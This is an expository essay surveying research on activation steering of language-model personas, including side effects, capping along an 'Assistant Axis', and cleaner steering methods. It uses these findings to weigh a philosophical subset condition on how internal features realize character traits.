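A steering strength of 0.02 therefore moves an activation by 2% of its typical length. In each Gemma model, 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and in Qwen 47 did. Only the behaviours of these directions counted as steered behaviours, but any of the 67 behaviours could appear as a side effect.

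Some behaviours, such as calming an angry customer, can only appear in response to certain prompts, so the team chose prompts that gave each behaviour a chance to appear. The six sets of 16 prompts included vague requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, complaints and questions on the edge of what a chatbot should answer. For each direction, the team found the widest range of strengths at which the text had not begun to degenerate, picked five evenly spaced values in that range, and generated four replies per prompt at each value. A judge model then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each steered model produced about 128,000 replies.

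The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in a cell, one takes a single prompt and fits a straight line through the judge's scores s at the different strengths. The slope of that line is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average of the strengths used. The cell's entry, M, is the average of β over all 96 prompts. Because some directions tolerate much stronger steering than others, Ong and colleagues multiply M by the width w of the range, which gives Δ = wM, the total change in score from one end of the range to the other.

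Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an experimenter steers toward humour at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reply scores 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 for thoroughness. The slope is −0.2 and the range is 4 wide, so Δ = −0.8, which means the thoroughness score falls by 0.8 points from the lowest steering strength to the highest.

Some cells will differ from zero by chance, so Ong and colleagues tested each one by comparing its average slope with how much the slope varied between prompts. They also corrected for the number of tests. Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 cells to test, so without the correction, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 170 false positives per matrix even if steering had no side effects.

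### How many side effects are there, and do they have a pattern?

Between 33 and 50% of the pairs passed the test, depending on the model, which comes to about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median one changes the score by 0.20 to 0.25, which a casual reader might not notice. The largest would be hard to miss. These are some of the strongest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
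|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working toward a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what was asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

Some of these changes are unsurprising. A model that answers only what was asked has little room for examples, and explaining things by analogy probably helps beginners. It is less obvious why a model that explains its refusals more clearly should also make more unrequested suggestions.

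Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, which is far less than steering toward a persona did. This suggests that not just any push on the activations would have the same effect, but the control covered only six cells of the matrix with one random seed, so some random directions may do more. A second judge model from a different family agreed closely with the first on the replies that both rated (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and on only four of them did the two rankings agree as closely as the team had required in advance.

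A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models, so the rows are largely scaled or reversed copies of one another. The pattern is an axis from terse replies to elaborate ones, which show more initiative, give more examples and lay more groundwork for learners. Neither a bias toward long replies in the judge's scores nor overlap among the 67 descriptions explains much of this pattern. It remained after the statistical effect of length was removed from the scores, and when the same judge rated unsteered replies for the same behaviours, the leading pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance. Roughly half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact after Ong and colleagues subtracted the axis.

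Different steering directions share many of their side effects. The size of a side effect depends far more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5 to 15%. Some behaviours, perhaps including taking initiative and giving examples, seem to change easily when a model is steered in almost any direction. A change in one of these behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the direction used has a distinctive effect on it.

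Steering toward one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other, 18 to 26% have effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made replies more open about uncertainty, but steering toward openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how much two directions overlap, can't account for this asymmetry because it has the same value whichever direction one starts from. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it explained 23%.

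Ong and colleagues had more success when they took the later layers into account. They used ordinary, unsteered text to estimate how the next few layers transform an activation, applied the same transformation to the steering direction, and measured how far the result pointed toward each behaviour. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method was right 68 to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Plain cosine similarity was nearly as good at this, but worse at ranking side effects overall. A side effect seems to depend on both the added vector and what the rest of the model does with it.

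### Other changes of manner

Side effects with a common core also occur with traits that are closer to a character. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference, in a model that could search the web, run code or ask its user questions. All five mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector moved the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of persistence by only 0.52. With the deference vector, the share of tool calls that consulted the user fell from 78% to 16%, although the label suggests it should rise. The vectors differed in how the model used its extra independence. With the autonomy vector, nearly half of its tool calls ran code, which it had never done before, and with the tool-use vector,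 88% were web searches. A vector's label reflects what researchers were looking for when they made it, and may not describe its main effect.

Steering also changes a model's manner in other ways that are plainly for the worse. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models of eight or nine billion parameters on 11 behaviours, including conscientiousness, the pursuit of wealth and willingness to use force. A judge model scored the replies on 15 features of discourse. The researchers tested each feature for each behaviour in each model, and 86% of the 495 tests showed a significant change. Replies became more ambiguous in 94% of the tests of ambiguity and more self-contradictory in 91% of the tests of self-contradiction, although both faults remained fairly uncommon. Formality and supporting evidence decreased more often than they increased. Reasoning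 became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

These tests combine steering toward a behaviour with steering away from it. If ambiguity rose with the trait and fell with its opposite, the two effects would tend to cancel out. Instead, ambiguity and contradiction rose in almost every case, which looks more like a result of disturbing the model than part of any trait.

Adarsh and colleagues could often reverse the side effects of steering by adding a second vector aimed at the affected feature. This returned the feature to its unsteered level in 78% of the cases they tried, while the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. So a model can often have the trait without the accompanying change of manner, though the test for the trait was only whether the model still favoured the same one of two given answers.

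### Topic and fluency

Steering can pull a reply away from the question, and at high strengths it can make the text incoherent. Smaller losses of fluency appear at much lower strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma-2 models, including steering, fine-tuning and ordinary prompting, with concepts rather than characters as the targets. A judge scored both fluency and expression of the concept from 0 to 2. In the smaller model, the method closest to adding a persona direction raised expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. Asking for the concept, in a prompt written by another model, raised expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by only 0.01. Expressing the concept therefore can't be what reduced fluency under the first method.

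Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety. The total damage generally grew with steering strength. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without also doing more damage overall.

Weak steering occasionally improved things it was not aimed at. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the improvements vanished or turned into losses. This suggests the improvements depended on the particular concept, because merely disturbing the model should help about equally in either direction.

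Steering can also improve fluency. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports experiments on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Across five models, steering toward more openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism raised fluency scores, while steering toward the low end of a trait tended to lower them slightly. A conscientious character might write more carefully, but it is harder to see why a neurotic one would write more fluently, so that gain may well come from something else encoded in the neuroticism direction.

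### Personality and tests of ability

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest changes in ability, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They gave models high and low settings of each Big Five trait, ten personas in all, and ran them on six standard tests. (Izawa and colleagues reproduce a method for finding persona directions from a different Chen group.)

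Their technique alters selected neurons, individual units in the MLP part of each layer, rather than adding a direction to the residual stream. They first looked for neurons that are active more often in replies high in a trait than in replies low in it, or the reverse. While the model was running, they boosted the neurons associated with the persona and suppressed those associated with its opposite. Because the intervention directly changes only the chosen neurons, its side effects may differ from those of a persona direction.

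Steering toward each of the ten personas raised scores on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered scores on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. These figures are averages over four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The largest drop on BBH was 39.5 points, under low extraversion, which would take the models from an unsteered average of about 62% to about 22%.

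Both effects appear at opposite ends of every trait. Models followed instructions better whether they were steered to be more agreeable or less, so the improvement presumably has little to do with agreeableness. The four unsteered models followed only about 42% of the IFEval prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement, and some general effect of altering the neurons may have produced the gain. The traits still made a difference. Averaged over models and tests, the gap between the high and low settings was about 12 points for openness and for extraversion, but only 4 for neuroticism.

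Chen and colleagues see a parallel with human psychology. They drew predictions from research on people, such as that high openness should help with thinking and high neuroticism should hinder it, and 14 of 19 comparisons matched their predictions. But the high setting did better than the low one on average for every trait except neuroticism, and the predictions also favoured the high setting for most traits. If low settings tend to do more damage regardless of the trait, that would be enough to produce much of the agreement.

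A further experiment used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. The effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at seven billion parameters and had almost disappeared at fourteen billion, while the effect on instruction following was large at every size. Perhaps larger models' reasoning is harder to disrupt. However, the experiment covered only one model family, and even the largest model tested is small compared with the models most people use.

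The losses also depend on the method of steering. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) describes another method that alters neurons for the Big Five personality traits, applied to Llama-3-8B, one of Chen and colleagues' four models. The unsteered model solved 78.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the ten personality settings it solved between 69.3% and 79.8%, and two settings did slightly better than the unsteered model. The largest loss was therefore 9.5 points, much smaller than the 39.5-point fall. Scores on a common-sense test hardly changed.

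Results for added vectors are just as varied. Izawa and colleagues found that persona steering lowered general ability, but generally by less when they steered only a few attention heads. When they steered toward harmful traits, however, some of the broader interventions did less damage to knowledge and instruction following. *PERSONA* (2026) reports no loss on a broad test of knowledge, but its method sets the steering strength for each question, and on that test the strength was close to zero. The result is weak evidence about the effects of steering because the model was barely steered.

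### Short answers and the people who mark them

Multiple-choice tests leave little room for a character to affect the answer, while written answers leave more. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) had three models write short answers to ten school assignments in science and English, taken from a public set for students in grades 8 to 10. They used added persona directions to steer the models toward each of seven traits (evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic) and toward its opposite. A separate model, GPT-5.2, marked the answers, and Wu and Henriksson converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

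Steering toward the traits changed quality much more in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, than in the largest, Qwen3-32B. The average absolute change was 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. Quality differed significantly from the unsteered condition in 13 of the 14 steered conditions in Qwen3-4B, and in none in Qwen3-32B. The largest drop in Qwen3-4B was 0.42, when it was steered toward humour. In a third model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest drop was 0.44, when it was steered toward evil.

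Larger models may be more robust, which could also explain the reasoning scores, but some of the difference between the two Qwen models could come from how strongly each was steered. Wu and Henriksson set α to 2 in every model and did not rescale the directions, so the strength of steering varied with the length of each direction. Activations may also be much longer in one model than in another. Scaling each steering vector to the typical length of an activation, as Ong and colleagues do, would help to separate the two explanations.

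Steering harmed answers to English assignments more than answers to science ones. In Qwen3-4B, the average shift was 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science, and none of the traits had much effect on answers to a question about transport across cell membranes. This difference makes sense if character matters mainly where there is something to interpret, but the failures were often not matters of interpretation. Steered models invented evidence, contradicted themselves and left planning notes in their answers. In the small model, steering away from each of the seven traits also lowered quality. Steering toward seriousness and factual accuracy, the opposites of humour and hallucination, did some of the worst damage. A more factual student should not write worse answers about a text, so these losses are hard to attribute to the character.

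In a second experiment, the steered models did the marking. Models steered toward evil or impoliteness marked more harshly, and those steered toward goodness or optimism marked more leniently. Average marks moved by no more than 0.03 in the two Qwen models, but steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its marks by 0.233. For a school, these shifts make marking less accurate. They are also much easier to recognize as somebody's conduct than the side effects in the first experiment, because they are roughly what one would expect from a kind or an unpleasant teacher.

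Other changes in performance can also be seen as part of the persona. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering models toward openness improved their creativity and adaptability but made them worse at managing responsibilities. Steering toward agreeableness helped them handle anger but slightly hurt their performance on tasks that require standing up for oneself. Psychologists have found similar trade-offs in people. In *Beyond Static Personas*, a model steered toward low openness resisted writing an imaginative fairy tale. This would be a failure on a test of instruction following, but a person with no taste for fantasy might well have done the same.

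## Do the side effects come from the persona feature or from the way it is steered?

The subset condition compares the powers of two properties of a model, but steering experiments measure the effects of interfering with the model. Those effects need not come from the powers of either property. Suppose a doctor tests what a hormone does by injecting a patient with enough gland extract to raise the hormone to fifty times its normal level in blood. If the patient faints, the cause may be the hormone, another substance in the extract, or the size of the dose.

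The side effects of steering have the same three possible sources: the persona feature itself, other content that the extraction procedure mixed into the persona direction, and activations that steering has pushed outside their normal range. The persona feature is the internal state that the direction is supposed to pick out, such as the state a model is in when it is being funny because a user asked for a joke. Only the feature's own effects count among its powers, so we can't judge whether the subset condition holds until we have some idea which effects those are.

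The toy model from earlier shows how the sources can combine. Its humour direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose the second number tracks humour and the third tracks sloppy phrasing. Adding five times the direction then raises humour by 3 and sloppiness by 4, even if humour does not itself cause sloppiness. In the steered activation, (2, 4, 4), both numbers are more than twice their averages of 1.6 and 1.8 under prompts that asked for humour. Later layers may respond to such large values in ways they otherwise never do.

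One could object that out-of-range effects are still conditional powers of the feature. If humour makes text incoherent when the activation is far too large, then humour has the power to make text incoherent *if the activation is far too large*. But this is a power of humour only if humour contributes something. If an equally oversized activation without the humour would have the same effect, the effect comes from the size. (Size alone probably doesn't explain most changes of manner, since the random directions that Ong and colleagues tried changed very little.)

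Philosophers of causation call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed", and steering is a clear example. Steering can still be informative. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* proposes that an intervention on X is well defined for studying Y if X's effect on Y is well defined and the intervention lets us identify that effect reliably, directly or indirectly. One indirect method is to steer toward the same trait in several ways and see which side effects change.

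### What the contrast prompts put into the direction

A persona direction may contain more than the trait, because the contrasting prompts, which Izawa and colleagues print in full, also differ in other ways. Every trait-inducing prompt opens by describing the model as, for example, a "Humorous assistant", and every suppressing prompt opens by describing it as a "helpful assistant". All six directions may therefore point partly away from helpfulness. One humour prompt includes an instruction to be entertaining even if that makes replies somewhat less efficient, while its counterpart includes one to be clear and direct. The prompts for passion include instructions to use vivid metaphors and end with a call to action, and those for hallucination include instructions to give plenty of specific detail.

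A model steered toward humour may ramble because the prompts used to extract the direction described rambling. Likewise, a model steered toward passion may urge its user to act because the prompts for that direction described urging. We can't count these effects among the feature's powers until someone extracts each direction again with both sets of prompts asking for equal clarity, or equal urging.

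Other cases are harder to classify. While checking the judge model's scores by hand, Izawa and colleagues noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, mostly when the model was steered toward passion, humour or sycophancy. They suggest that steering had amplified emotional intensity. This intensity could be a real part of an excitable character, or something the prompts added.

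### Steering through three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the vector is added. Their main measure of damage was a coherence score from 0 to 100. The judge scored each reply on whether it showed a clear understanding of the question, regardless of whether it was correct. Three people agreed with the judge on about 92% of pairs of replies, but the pairs were easy to judge because one reply had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

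In both models, coherence collapsed as steering became stronger, and it did so at lower strengths when a trait was amplified than when it was suppressed. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than about 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. Instruction following declined modestly, and only after coherence had begun to fail. The collapse therefore doesn't look like a loss of knowledge. A multiple-choice answer takes a single token, but in a long reply the model has to continue from each strange word it writes, so small disturbances can probably build up.

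To find out where the persona comes from, Izawa and colleagues extracted separate directions before and after each attention and MLP part. The direction in the residual stream turned sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed almost constant. They scored each attention head in that layer by how far its contribution pointed along the layer's total persona direction:

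score of head *i* = (head *i*'s contribution to the persona direction) · (the whole attention layer's persona direction)

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in a projection. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits.

They then compared steering through these heads with steering elsewhere, using the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For amplifying humour in Qwen, the usual method of adding the vector to the residual stream after the MLP scored 17.8, and steering through the three heads scored 60.7. Across six traits, each amplified and suppressed, the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Since the same model can be much funnier with no greater loss of coherence, we can exclude much of the incoherence under the usual method from the humour feature's powers.

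An experiment that switched the heads off supports this. Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores hardly changed. Zeroing random heads did not reduce the trait. The model therefore seems able to write clearly without whatever these heads contribute to a persona.

The result has limits. Llama's three exceptions were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where adding the vector to the residual stream just after attention worked better than steering through the heads. For hallucination, the first method scored 56.3 and the second 38.5. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers. Because the same heads serve traits as different as malice and helplessness, they look more like general machinery for style than like the humour feature in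 particular.

One can vary the steering method as well as the location. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the direction fixed and calculates the least disruptive way to turn an activation toward it by a set amount without changing the activation's length. If two methods use the same direction and produce the trait equally strongly, any difference between their side effects must come from the method.

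### Steering that imitates a prompt

Asking a model to be sycophantic also changes its activations, without any added vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. The instruction changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

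They therefore built a method that sets the strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z

Here z is the steering vector and λ(h) is the steering strength, a non-negative number that a small trained component calculates from the activation h. In the version that worked best on personas, they trained both z and λ to match the activations that a prompt produces. They also trained versions with a constant strength, and versions that intervene at every layer instead of one.

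Comparing these methods fairly requires holding coherence equal, since almost any method can force a trait if the text may fall apart. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until each method's replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and then measured the trait. These are the scores out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
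| Difference of means, one layer, constant | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, varying by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, varying by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The top row shows the usual way of steering with a persona direction. A better vector, still added at constant strength in one layer, improves the result by 14 to 29 points, as one would expect if the usual direction contains other content. Varying the strength by token helps further. Spreading the intervention over all layers gives the largest gains, and varying the strength then makes little difference. Perhaps many small pushes keep activations closer to their normal range than one large push does.

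In the first model, prompting produces three times as much sycophancy as the usual method at the same coherence. Incoherence that appears only with the usual method can't be a necessary effect of sycophancy, and we can remove it from the feature's powers too.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the internal effect of a prompt. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as far off as not steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they intervened, so the model's internal state there was further from the prompted state than it was without steering. Later layers partly corrected this. From the tenth layer on, the all-layer method with varying strength came closer to the prompted state than differently worded versions of the same instruction came to one another. Side effects that remain under this method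 are much better candidates for powers of the feature.

The all-layer method still had at least one side effect, which was less relevant answers. On a benchmark of 500 concepts (topics and features of text, not personas), it expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did in Gemma-2-2B, but its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. This loss of relevance may therefore not come only from clumsy steering, although the method may also just have pushed the concept harder than the prompt had.

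### How far outside the normal range?

Researchers often picture a model's ordinary activations as lying on a manifold, a curved surface within the much larger space of possible activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this picture to explain why performance declines as α grows. Adding a vector moves the activation in a straight line while the surface curves away, and the later layers become less reliable as the activation gets further from the surface. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theory.

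*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a more direct test that used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations gave outputs closer to unsteered ones than steering in a straight line did. But days of the week have a simple cyclical order, and a persona may not have such a simple curve.

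*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under assumptions that fit common designs, that steered activations are unnatural in a strict sense. A model can receive only countably many prompts, so its ordinary activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a difference-of-means vector has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto another of these points, so no prompt would have produced the steered state.

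They illustrated this in three small models with a persona direction for evil. An algorithm that tries every token in turn could recover a prompt from its ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token on steered activations. When they used the nearest available tokens instead, these mostly reproduced the original prompt, and the model gave its ordinary, harmless answer.

The proof is about exact matches, so even a push too weak to change a single word would produce a state that no prompt matches. Side effects depend on how close steered states come to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. Their result does rule out a prompt and a vector putting the model into exactly the same state, with the same powers. At most, the two states share the persona feature and differ in other ways, and any of those differences might cause a side effect.

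### The Assistant Axis and capping

So far the targets have been single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and an oracle. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 replies. After discarding replies in which a judge model could not detect the role, they averaged the activations for each role and calculated:

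Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean over the fully played roles)

Moderate steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When told it was a debugger, the unsteered Qwen still called itself Qwen, while the steered Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen often invented a human past.

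The source of the mystical style is unclear. The roles furthest from the Assistant include ghosts, bards and prophets, so an average over all the roles may well contain some mysticism, and a different list might have given a different result. The style appears mainly under extreme steering, which suggests that it comes from pushing activations outside their normal range. But something similar can happen without steering. In a long conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen's activations drifted away from the Assistant end, and one of its replies to a simulated user included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The user had been pressing for this sort of talk, which weakens the example, but an oversized steering vector can't have caused the reply.

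A persona can differ from the Assistant without being mystical. Alex Carter, for example, isn't the Assistant and talks like a software developer. This doesn't settle whether a low position on the axis has the power to produce mystical prose, which may depend on the model.

Capping is a gentler intervention, which changes an activation only if it falls below a chosen level on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

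Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the activation's position along it, and τ (tau) is the minimum position allowed. If the position is 0.6 and τ is 2, the bracket equals −1.4, so the formula adds 1.4v and moves the activation to 2. If the position is 5.6, the bracket equals 0 and nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They capped eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. With the best settings, the models kept their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly. Capping can therefore keep a model near the Assistant's usual position without reducing its ability, and if stronger steering along the same axis reduces ability, that loss isn't a power of occupying the usual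 position. The test provides less evidence about movement in the other direction. Ordinary questions tend to keep a model near the Assistant end even without capping, so capping probably made only small changes on these benchmarks.

Capping can also show whether an effect depends on the axis. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning models on different descriptions of AI users moved their activations away from the Assistant end. Capping this movement left the models' endorsement of what they had learned unchanged, so the movement did not cause the endorsement, though the two occurred together. *Many Are My Names* (2026) separates the movement that steering causes directly from the movement that the model's later layers produce in response. Steering with any vector that overlaps the axis automatically moves activations along it, so the study estimates this passive share from randomly chosen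 features and subtracts it from the total.

### Why cleaner steering is not enough

Side effects that remain under the cleanest available steering method may still not come from the persona feature, because a method can produce the right behaviour through the wrong pathway. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which an altered activation can be unnatural. The change may be harmless because it has no effect on the next layers. Or it may be "pernicious", activating a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never use but that can still produce the behaviour the experimenter expected. A vector might make replies funny through a pathway that no request for a joke ever activates, and any remaining side effects could then come from that pathway.

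Keeping activations close to normal doesn't rule out that an intervention works by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to do nothing on any of the test prompts. They then intervened to change simple choices, such as whether "he" or "she" comes next, and checked which successes disappeared when they turned the planted pathways off. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations were worse than chance at identifying these successes, which tended to score as closer to natural than the others.

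Interventions optimized for success were especially prone to use the planted pathways, so Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors warrant some caution. It is unclear how often this happens in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of it in GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of the successes of one specially restricted search, on a task about verb forms, depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Their detection method could be useful for studying personas. It reruns the model while holding each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output. If a steered reply stayed funny but stopped rambling under this restriction, the rambling would probably not be a power of humour. However, the method is unreliable when each unit is within its usual range and only their combination is abnormal.

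Behaviour also fails to determine which direction is the feature. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the output is roughly Jv, where J is a table of numbers describing how the output responds to the activation. If J cancels some other vector u, so that Ju = 0, then

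J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as v does. For listing side effects this is harmless, because two vectors with identical outputs have identical side effects. The difficulty is with vectors that agree on the trait and differ on everything else.

The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Two extraction methods sometimes produced vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, yet replies steered with either showed the trait about equally strongly. The replies would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

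The cleaner methods still rely on prompts to define the trait. The three heads in Izawa and colleagues' work have their own persona directions, but these come from the same contrasting prompts as the usual directions. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method to imitate prompts of the same kind. If a humour prompt also asks for inefficiency, a method that reproduces the prompt's effect perfectly will reproduce the inefficiency too, however it adds the vector to the model.

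Cleaner steering can also hide effects that do belong to the feature. Heyman and Vandeputte excluded persona replies from their training data if they scored below half the maximum for coherence, and researchers generally prefer methods that keep replies clear. If being funny makes a model digress, selecting for clear replies favours interventions that prevent the digressions. The feature would still have the power to cause them, but something else in the intervention would mask it.

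## Do extra effects violate the subset condition?

Suppose that careful experiments have excluded the effects of clumsy steering and impure directions, and that some side effects remain. These belong to the persona feature itself. It is tempting to conclude that the feature cannot realize the character after all. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If a feature realizes a character, every causal power of the character is also a power of the feature.
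2. Strengthening the feature causes changes, such as longer replies, that are no part of the character.
3. So the feature has powers that the character lacks.
4. So the feature fails the subset condition and does not realize the character.

Step 3 is fair enough, given that the effects are the feature's own. But step 4 doesn't follow. The first premise restricts the character, which may have no power that the feature lacks. It leaves the feature free to have more. One might as well argue that because some dogs are not spaniels, some spaniels are not dogs. In symbols, the condition requires

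powers(character) ⊆ powers(feature)

and step 3 establishes only that

powers(feature) ⊈ powers(character)

A feature can realize a persona and also have effects beyond those of the persona. If extra effects ruled out realization, scarlet would not realize red, because Alice the pigeon pecks at scarlet things and ignores other reds. Wilson's version of the account requires the persona's powers to be a proper subset of the feature's, so a feature with no extra powers would fail the condition.

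The argument needs the further premise that a realizer has only the powers of what it realizes. This is the strict form of Kim's principle of causal inheritance, and anyone who identifies the flattery feature with the model's flattering character is committed to it. Extra effects do refute this view, since identical things have the same powers. The phrase "the sycophancy direction" makes it easy to assume the two are identical without noticing.

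Engineers also have a practical reason to regard side effects as failures. When they steer a chatbot, they usually want to change one trait and leave everything else alone, so a direction that also lengthens replies is a poor tool, even though it may still realize the trait.

### Four ways to compare two lists of powers

Let a flatterer be a character with just two powers, to praise a user's work whatever its quality and to agree with a user's false claims. (Real flatterers can do more, but a short list makes the comparison easier.) Here are four features that someone might propose as its realizer:

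| Powers of the feature | Compared with {praise, agree} | Does it meet the subset condition? |
|---|---|---|
| {praise, agree, lengthen} | Surplus only | Yes |
| {praise, agree} | Exact match | Yes for Shoemaker in 2001, no for Wilson |
| {praise, lengthen} | Partial overlap | No, because "agree" is missing |
| {lengthen, capitalize} | No overlap | No, because both powers are missing |

Surplus powers appear in three of the four rows, the clearest success and both failures, so finding one barely helps us tell which row a case belongs to.

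The two philosophers differ on the exact match because Shoemaker's 2001 definition requires only a subset. But as Pineda and Vicente note, he immediately adds that the subset will be proper where the realized property is multiply realizable. Flattery surely is, since models with quite different internals can flatter. If two states with different powers both include the flatterer's powers, at most one can have exactly those powers, so at least one must have others too. We should therefore expect side effects to be normal and to vary from model to model. When Adarsh and colleagues steered three models, for example, reasoning became deeper in one and shallower in the other two, though the steering method may explain part of that difference.

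When the powers only partly overlap, the extra power to lengthen replies doesn't make up for the missing power to agree. One could instead propose a larger realizer. Philosophers distinguish a core realizer of pain, such as the firing of C-fibres, from a total realizer, which also includes whatever else pain requires. Similarly, if a second feature supplies the agreement, the two features together might realize the flatterer. One could also propose a smaller character, an admirer who praises everything but still corrects mistakes. Both are new hypotheses, and the evidence for the original one doesn't automatically support them.

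A feature with no overlap could still mislead an experimenter. If a judge model wrongly rates longer replies as warmer, a feature that only lengthens replies will raise the flattery score.

### Is surplus evidence for the account?

One could turn the argument for violation around and say that side effects support the subset account, because it predicts them. But a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a surplus has a 99% chance of turning up if the feature realizes the character in the subset sense and a 95% chance if it does not. Someone who began at 50% should then move to

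0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The second figure should be high because nearly every other view also allows for surplus. An older account, functionalism, treats pain as the property of having some state or other that plays pain's causal role. That state can do other things too, and Pineda and Vicente observe that realizers always have more powers than the functional properties they realize. *Determination, realization and mental causation* attributes another account to Cynthia and Graham Macdonald and to Yablo. On this account, mental properties stand to physical ones as red stands to scarlet, and scarlet has powers that red lacks. Wilson argues in *Non-Reductive Realization and the Powers-Based Subset Strategy* that any adequate account of non-reductive realization must guarantee the subset condition. If she is right, surplus could not favour one adequate account over another.

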